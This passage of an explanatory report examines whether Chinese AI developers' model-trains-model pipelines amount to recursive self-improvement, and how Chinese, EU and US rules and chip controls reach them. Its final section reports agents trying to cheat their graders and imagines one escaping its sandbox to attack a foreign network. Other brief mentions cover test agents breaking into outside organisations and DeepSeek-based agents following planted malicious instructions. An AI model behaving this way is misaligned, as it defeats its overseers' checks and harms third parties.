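Some of the developers' claims go beyond training data. Moonshot AI says K3 wrote MiniTriton, a compiler that turns programs into instructions for graphics chips. In Moonshot's tests, MiniTriton matched or beat two established compilers, Triton and PyTorch's own, on the benchmarks it supports. It also ran the training of a small language model from start to finish, with results close to those of the reference version.

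K3 also designed a chip to run a tiny model built on K3's own architecture, working alone for 48 hours with open-source design tools. The design covers 4 square millimetres and generates more than 8,700 tokens per second in simulation. Moonshot calls it an early proof of concept, and it uses a 45-nanometre process, which was advanced in the late 2000s. Both projects show that K3 can complete long engineering tasks, but Moonshot doesn't say it used either to build K3. The early K3's kernel work is the better example of a model contributing to its own development.

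*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, includes a scale for AI's role in writing operators, the basic computations that kernels perform. At level 2, AI adapts established templates and runs fixed tests. At level 4, people set targets for correctness and speed, and AI designs, writes, tunes and repairs the operators by itself. At level 5, AI also finds opportunities to redesign software and hardware together. Moonshot's 24-hour kernel test roughly fits level 4, because K3 worked alone on tasks that people had set.

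MiniMax, another Chinese developer, makes the broader claim that an internal version of its M2.7 model handles 30 to 50 per cent of its reinforcement-learning team's workflow, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. The model searches the literature, tracks experiments, finds faults and fixes code, while researchers step in for critical decisions. The article doesn't define the percentage, which could refer to hours, tasks or steps.

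In one experiment, M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds improving a model's programming performance. In each round it analysed failures, changed the code, tested the result and decided whether to keep the change. MiniMax reports a 30 per cent gain on its internal evaluations. If M2.7 used the same evaluations to decide which changes to keep, part of that gain may be luck. Among 100 changes that have no effect, each tested with a typical random error of one point, the best will appear to gain about 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Sun and colleagues in which up to 20.7 per cent of the improvements accepted by existing evaluation methods were false.

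Universities are building similar loops. ASI-Evolve, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, creates variations of AI models and alters their training and data, according to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*. Live Science describes A-Evolve-Training, which used the results of each round to choose its next experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. After four rounds, the model's scores had risen modestly.

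Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, said in September 2026 that it would spend about 60 per cent of the net proceeds from a US$5 billion fundraising on its next models and a "fully self-training system", CNA reports. Z.ai presumably doesn't have such a system yet, since it is raising money for one.

American companies make similar claims. According to Der Spiegel, Anthropic says that AI writes more than 80 per cent of the code for its AI systems, but its developers still have to check that code line by line. OpenAI's Codex team used early versions of GPT-5.3 Codex to find bugs during training, manage deployment and evaluate test results. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, DeepLearning.AI quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. Anthropic is more reserved and considers it most likely, of three scenarios, that AI will continue to speed up software engineering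 while people keep control of model research.

These figures aren't comparable. MiniMax counts part of one team's workflow, Anthropic counts code, and Moonshot says only that K3 did most of one kind of task. All three measure how much work the model does, which can rise without any improvement in the next model. For example, a company could let AI write nearly all of its code but lose most of the time saved to checking it.

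### Whether the cycle gets faster

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the speed of such a loop with three quantities. Recursive gain is how much more productive research becomes as AI gets more capable. Delay is how long that benefit takes to feed back into research. Frontier hardness is how much harder improvements become to find as AI advances. If a new model makes research 10 per cent more productive but the next improvement takes 15 per cent more work, progress slows by about 4 per cent.

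The effect also depends on which part of the work gets faster. Suppose building a model takes ten months, two of them spent preparing data and environments. If an existing model made that preparation ten times faster, the total would fall to 8.2 months. To save much more, the developer would have to shorten the other eight months of training, testing and deciding what to try next. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) similarly argues that today's agents make training and other products of research more efficient, but not the research process itself.

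DeepSeek's release dates seem to show acceleration. V4 came 16 months after V3, while V4.1-Flash came about five months after the V4 preview and six weeks after the retrained V4-Flash. V4.1-Flash was also a substantial update. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) describes a new backbone nearly twice the size of V4-Flash's. But companies often develop several models in parallel, and they choose when to release them and what to call them. DeepSeek also took its first outside investment in 2026, which may have paid for more staff and chips.

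Computing power used per unit of progress would be a better measure. Moonshot's figure for K3's scaling efficiency comes closest, but it doesn't separate the effect of better data from that of changes in architecture. The Qwen team compared computing time for two training methods on one model, so its figures don't show a trend across generations.

### Where self-training could run out

The base model may limit what these pipelines can achieve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if a model got it right at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, models trained by reinforcement learning did much better than their base models. With hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more.

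If a base model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning may raise that rate to 50 per cent, which makes the model far more useful but doesn't let it solve any problem it couldn't solve before. Some of the base models' successes could be lucky guesses, but when Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems, they found at least one valid solution to most of them.

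*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reaches a different conclusion. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. So reinforcement learning can probably add abilities under some conditions. It is unclear how often this happens in a model the size of V4 or K3. If it is rare, a developer needs better pre-training, or teaching from a stronger model, to raise the limit on what its models can do.

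A second risk is that errors and omissions accumulate when each generation learns from the last. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small model on text from its previous version. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one passage in 1,000 and a model writes 1,000 passages, there is a 37 per cent chance that none contains it. In that case, a successor trained only on those passages can't learn the fact.

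Developers can avoid the worst of this by keeping the original human text in the training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that models got steadily worse when synthetic text replaced human text, but not when it was added to the human text. The Chinese pipelines resemble the safer approach, since they mix model-written text with human text and filter much of it. A milder loss of variety could still go unnoticed, and the Qwen team tried to limit that risk in mid-training.

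Self-training also works best where something outside the model can check the answer. Bai and colleagues cite two audits. One found that models repair their own code usefully only when running the code gives strong feedback, and the other found that they don't improve their own reasoning without outside feedback. In Bai and colleagues' own robot experiments, repairing an earlier program beat writing a new one in all eight controlled comparisons. But when they allowed for the number of attempts each method could choose from, repair won five and lost three, so some of the apparent learning came from trying several times and keeping the best result.

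This limit affects AI research unevenly. An engineer can time a new kernel in minutes and check that its results are correct. A new architecture may look good in a small trial but disappoint at full size, so the real test can take weeks on thousands of chips. Kernel work is therefore an early candidate for automation, while choosing an architecture is harder to automate. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) similarly calls synthetic data and model judges standard building blocks but says the search for AI that improves its own architecture is still in its infancy.

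Computing power limits the whole process. Writing R1's fine-tuning data took only about 3 per cent of the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for training R1-Zero, creating the data and training R1, so using a better model to write the data would barely have reduced the total. Training agents also takes computing power to run their environments. Chinese companies have less computing power than their American rivals, partly because of export controls. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told CNA that Chinese researchers get a lot out of scarce hardware, but that the constraints "do still bite".

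### Yes, no and the test that decides

There is a good argument that these pipelines amount to AI improving AI, if the term is defined broadly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes recursive improvement as AI helping with its own research and development, which leads to better systems that help even more. It lists data-driven improvement as one mechanism, alongside changes to a system's code and cooperation among many agents. On this view, writing R1's training examples could be part of the process, just as rewriting V3's source code could. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the process can run through people, agents, graders and computers working together, so no single model has to rewrite itself.

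Each generation of these companies' models also seems to do harder work than the last, as one would expect if the models were getting better at improving AI. DeepSeek's models went from writing test inputs for R1 to grading open-ended answers for V4, and DeepSeek says it already uses V4 for in-house agentic coding. Moonshot's went from writing candidate answers for K2 to optimising kernels for K3.

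The same history also fits a company whose engineers are learning to delegate work to its models. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) doesn't count this as recursive self-improvement, because an outside designer's growing expertise doesn't make the system itself recursive. It also notes that a fixed improver can keep producing better results without getting better at improving. In DeepSeek's pipeline, much of what is new comes from answer keys, software tests and expert grades. People supplied most of these, and they would be useful to any competent learner.

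Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. That may be right for unlimited improvement, but a model could still speed up the development of its successors for several generations on chips that people designed and bought.

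Whether these pipelines amount to AI improving AI depends most on speed. A faster development cycle alone wouldn't show that the models were responsible, though, because money, staff and chips can all shorten a cycle. Both sides accept that gains pass from one model to the next, so that doesn't settle the dispute. The degree of human control doesn't settle it either, because a loop could accelerate under close human direction or make no progress without any.

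The signal test can settle the question if someone runs it as a swap test, with K2 and K3 each teaching an identical student. If the student taught by K3 does no better, then better teaching doesn't explain Moonshot's progress. If it does do better, and the margin widens with each later model, there is a strong case that these pipelines amount to AI improving AI. The same method works for kernels, with an older and a newer model given the same code and the same number of hours.

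Outsiders could now run a small test of whether Kimi K3 is better than K2 at improving other models. In PostTrain Bench, an agent tries to improve small open models by post-training them within a fixed limit of time and computing power. In Moonshot AI's tests, K3 scored 36.6, behind Claude Fable 5 at 41.4 and just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.6. The table includes five models from other companies but no earlier Kimi model. Because the weights of K2 and K3 are public, anyone with enough hardware could run both on the benchmark, though the result would cover only a small part of Moonshot's pipeline.

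## Which governments can regulate these pipelines, and how?

No Western government had to approve the release of K2's and K3's weights, and none can take the files back. It is tempting to conclude that the pipelines behind these models are beyond any Western regulator's reach. But a government can act at four points:

1. the training run, in which existing models write data and grade answers
2. the inputs, above all advanced chips
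3. the product, when a company sells access to the model or hosts it
4. the weights, after people have downloaded them

The claim is weakest for products and strongest for downloaded weights.

### The training run under Chinese law

The Chinese government has the most direct power over these training runs, because the companies and their staff are mostly in China. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public there. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. All three developers offer public chatbots in China, so they fall under these rules.

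Article 7 requires companies to use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property and take steps to make the data more accurate and diverse. Article 8 requires clear labelling rules, trained annotators and spot checks. During an inspection under Article 19, a company must explain the source and amount of its training data, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work. Chinese officials can therefore demand many of the details missing from the public reports on V4 and K3, although they don't have to publish the answers.

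TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, required companies to reject any data source in which more than 5 per cent of the material was illegal or harmful. It also required staff to check at least 4,000 training records by hand, and 96 per cent had to pass. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025. If Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens came in records of 500 tokens each, a sample of 4,000 records would cover one token in 18 million. That is enough to expose a source full of banned material, but it would almost certainly miss a few hundred model-written textbook pages with a wrong definition of entropy.

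These rules deal mainly with what a chatbot may tell the public. They don't limit how much of a model's training data another model may write, and it's unclear how a duty to train annotators applies when the annotator is V4. Article 2 also exempts organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A teacher model that DeepSeek uses only internally would probably not need its own registration, although inspectors could ask about it when examining the public chatbot.

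The standards committee also has a separate AI Safety Governance Framework. Its second version, from September 2025, includes the risk that AI systems could escape human control and recommends that people keep the final say over important decisions. The framework is guidance without penalties, and it sets no point at which a developer must stop using one model to build the next.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the oversight is in practice. The reported data-security probe into DeepSeek and Moonshot suggests officials are willing to investigate leading companies. But data security is a different concern from models that grade their successors, and Beijing also wants its companies to catch up with American rivals.

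### European law and the training run

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company has no office there. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks, as large language models can. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, mention direct downloads as one way of placing a model on the market, so giving the weights away doesn't exempt a developer.

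Articles 53 and 54 give these providers five main duties:

- keep technical documentation, including where the training data came from, and show it to the authorities on request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it

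The EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from having to keep documentation, give information to other companies and appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and a training summary, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. To qualify, a model's licence must let people use, change and share it freely. DeepSeek V4's MIT licence does this, but Moonshot's K3 licence is more restrictive, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that limit commercial use. The Qwen4-Max Preview can't qualify while Alibaba keeps its weights private.

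The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk, meaning those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. Their providers must test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

DeepSeek hasn't published a total for V4-Pro, but a rough estimate is possible. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 49 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on about 33 trillion tokens:

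6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

That puts V4-Pro's pre-training alone at 97 per cent of the threshold. Under Recital 111 of the Act, computing used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data also counts. R1's extra training took about 5 per cent as many GPU-hours as V3's main run. The same proportion for V4-Pro would bring its total to about 10.2 × 10²⁴, just over the threshold. This estimate is too rough to settle whether V4-Pro crosses it, but it shows that using models to train other models can determine whether a developer faces the strictest duties.

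Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This extension covers V3, R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, but not V4, Qwen3.8-Max or K3, which came later.

### Does any European duty touch self-training?

The AI Act doesn't limit how much of its training work a company may hand over to models. The closest requirement is the public summary. The Commission's July 2025 template for it has a synthetic data section where the provider states whether AI models generated training data for the new model. The provider must name any models it used that are on the market and describe unreleased ones in general terms. For Qwen3, a complete answer would include the Qwen2.5 models that wrote its textbook passages. It's less clear whether the section covers V4's specialists, because the student model wrote the text and the specialists supplied only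 probabilities.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists self-improvement and the automation of AI research among the capabilities that providers should consider when they look for systemic risks. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, and a company that doesn't sign can show compliance in another way.

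DeepSeek may have had these rules in mind anyway. V4's model card has a "model dependencies" field, as does the Code's documentation form. In the form, the field is for models made by modifying an existing one, and the entry for every other model is "N/A". If DeepSeek was following the form, that explains the "N/A" on V4's card.

There is a serious argument that the training run itself lies outside the Act, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, describes the same disagreement among legal experts over whether the Act applies to American companies' test agents that broke into outside organisations.

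For a training run in Hangzhou, the dispute affects when the European Commission can act more than what it can do. The Commission can't inspect a run it doesn't know about, and it has no power to halt one in China. Once the model is on the EU market, the Commission can demand documents about how the developer trained it, but a developer that would rather keep this information secret can give up that market instead.

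### What Brussels has asked

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can examine models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a group the size of Alibaba, 3 per cent would be billions of euros.

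The Commission used the powers within weeks, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the Commission's AI Office, and required them to supply the summary and explain how they follow copyright rules.

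Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler's date may be more reliable because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq also puts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, while Virkkunen's own figures, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, are about ten companies for security and about 20 for copyright and training data.

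Virkkunen confirmed in both TVN24 and Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but she named only OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are obvious candidates, though MiniMax, Z.ai and others would also fit the description. It isn't public whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot got a request, or whether the Commission considers any of them compliant. Receiving a request does not mean a company has been found to have broken the law.

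The template requires the names of large public datasets and a list of the web domains from which the provider took the most text. V4's model card describes the pre-training data only in general terms, so it would not be enough on its own. DeepSeek may have prepared a separate summary.

### Chips

The United States has more power over hardware than Europe has over training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened the policy by moving some chips from presumed refusal of a licence to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume that the seller ships to American customers. Buyers must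 also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

Chinese companies have ordered few Nvidia H200s, the best chips they can buy under this policy, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributes this to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thinks are many years behind.

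The export rules covered chips sold to Chinese companies, and *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) describes guidance from May that the rules also cover their subsidiaries abroad. But renting someone else's chips in another country appeared to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

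Alibaba was one of those customers, renting Nvidia hardware through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*. The article doesn't link the arrangement to a particular Qwen model, but it shows that a Chinese developer can run its computing outside China, where other governments have authority over the building and its power supply.

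BIS moved against these rentals in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on the 19th, and the bureau states openly that it wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. The rule works as follows:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to a company with headquarters in China. The same applies to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to Macau.
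- The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the size of the numbers it handles. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that data centres count together if they share computing resources or workloads.
- Chips that are already in a data centre can also come under the rule if the centre starts using them for this purpose.
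- Existing providers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A licence is also necessary when someone uses the remote access to train models for Chinese companies.

News reports translate the threshold differently. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates it to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Both can be right, because a newer chip counts for more units. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

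### How much training fits under the threshold?

The developers' own figures show what 750 such chips could do. Running day and night, they provide 18,000 GPU-hours a day:

| Job | Reported GPU-hours | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| V3's main training run | 2,788,000 | 155 days |
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | 101,000 | 5.6 days |
| Writing R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 6.7 hours |
| On-policy distillation for Qwen3-8B | 1,800 | 2.4 hours |

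The comparison is approximate because DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and the Qwen figure may refer to different hardware. The models are also smaller than today's, and training agents over many steps takes more computing than training a model to solve equations. Still, the threshold constrains pre-training a large model far more than using an older model to write training data or teach a smaller one.

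The rule's licence requirements don't depend on how a company trains, so they are the same for runs on human-written and model-written text. Scarce chips may make self-training more attractive, because distillation takes little computing power once a developer has a strong teacher. But training the teacher takes large runs, which the controls make harder. The controls can therefore slow these pipelines at the start of each new generation, but they don't reach the later stages, where developers rely heavily on earlier models.

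The rule also excludes commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers use to suggest products. Alibaba is both an online retailer and a model developer, so a data centre that rents chips to it may have to establish whether Alibaba is using them for product recommendations or model development.

### How firm are the chip controls?

BIS may not have the legal authority for the new rule. It previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also lobbied for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, BIS now claims that its 2023 rules already banned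 such rentals, which would mean that some past training by Chinese companies relied on illegal exports. A court could strike down part of the rule if that claim is wrong.

BIS can also target individual companies. On 23 November it added Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, to the Entity List, along with Megaspeed and several related companies. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse by default, according to Yeni Safak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. Apex buys computing capacity in Southeast Asia for Alibaba. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but no specific violation, and Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

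Alibaba says it will challenge the listing, and it has already had some success in American courts. In late October, a federal judge blocked some of the restrictions that resulted from the Pentagon listing Alibaba as a company linked to the Chinese military, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

As of June 2026, DeepSeek was not on the US Entity List. A panel of US agencies had approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). A listing would cut DeepSeek off from American suppliers, but it wouldn't stop Americans from using models DeepSeek had already published.

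The controls also depend on governments in Southeast Asia. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties. China can also put pressure on the United States. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the chip rules, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

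### Products sold or hosted in the West

Foreign governments can regulate the products that Chinese developers sell in their markets. If a company sells a chatbot or API access to people in Paris, French and EU law apply to the sale. The European Commission can tell a provider to reduce a model's risks and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall it, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

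Italian regulators have acted against DeepSeek in two cases, with mixed results. In January 2025 the data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, after DeepSeek said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app also disappeared from the Italian app stores. A year later, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to warn users more clearly that its answers may be false.

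Neither case concerned how DeepSeek trains its models. A regulator that wanted to change training by regulating the product would have to make those changes a condition of sale. A developer with few paying customers in Europe might prefer to leave the market, and its weights would remain available.

Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in early 2025, and Australia and Taiwan imposed similar bans on government systems. These bans bind public employees and protect official data, but they don't require DeepSeek to do anything.

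### American state laws

Three American states have frontier-AI measures that could be relevant to these pipelines, but none restricts automated training. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but, unlike the EU's recital, SB 53 doesn't mention the computing used to generate synthetic data. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

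Alibaba is far above the revenue limit, but the computing threshold is a bigger obstacle to applying the law. By the estimate above, V4-Pro's pre-training used about a tenth of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A model that used 100 billion parameters for each token would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, five times as many as V4-Pro used. K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are larger than V4-Pro, but their developers haven't published how much computing they used in total, so California couldn't tell from public information whether the law covers them.

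California's SB 53 requires a large developer's plan to cover catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send California regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. This is the American rule closest to the subject, because using a model to grade or train its successor is an internal use. But "catastrophic" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so an older model that writes maths exercises for a new one is very unlikely to qualify.

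New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims to California's law but requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models made by distilling a frontier model. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315, another state measure on frontier AI, would raise the same question of whether a Chinese company has enough presence in the state for the state's courts to act.

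The main weakness of state law here is enforcement against foreign companies. California's attorney general could sue a company that sells to Californians, but would have trouble collecting a penalty from one with no American assets. The maximum penalty is also only $1 million per violation. Alibaba could face real consequences because it has a cloud business in the United States, but DeepSeek could probably ignore a judgment.

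### Weights already downloaded

Governments have the least control over a model once its developer has released the weights. Each downloaded copy works without the developer, so an order to withdraw K3 would affect only the places that still distribute it. The US rule on exporting model weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covered only closed-weight models. The bureau never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. An American export rule is also poorly suited to weights that come from China.

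Most people don't run trillion-parameter models at home. They use copies hosted by companies, many of them in the West. Microsoft and Amazon both began offering DeepSeek's R1 on their cloud services within days of its release. A Western regulator can require these hosts to test a model, limit its use or remove it. It can also regulate Hugging Face, where many people download the weights. Determined users would keep their copies after such an order, but the model would be much less convenient for everyone else.

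Regulators could also treat a company that modifies the model as its new provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this usually happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training. For V4-Pro, a third is about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as much as pre-training V3 took. A European company could give V4-Pro the same proportion of extra training that R1 received and stay well below that threshold. It would be responsible for its own changes where other rules apply, but it wouldn't have to account for V4's training data.

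Regulators can test an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of several DeepSeek models. It found that agents built on the most secure of them were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. But a regulator outside China can't order DeepSeek to correct the step in its pipeline that caused such a fault.

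### The US–China dialogue

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover parts of these pipelines that neither government can regulate alone. In September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, though the American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". Both governments set the next exchange for November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

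Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said the US wanted the two countries to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported Xi saying more broadly that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

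Shared testing practices could eventually matter for a pipeline like DeepSeek's, where engineers already see agents try to cheat their graders. If such an agent broke out of its sandbox and attacked a foreign network, Beijing could use the incident channel to warn Washington. Neither government has proposed a limit on how much of a model's training other models may do. The talks are unlikely to produce such a limit soon, because Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
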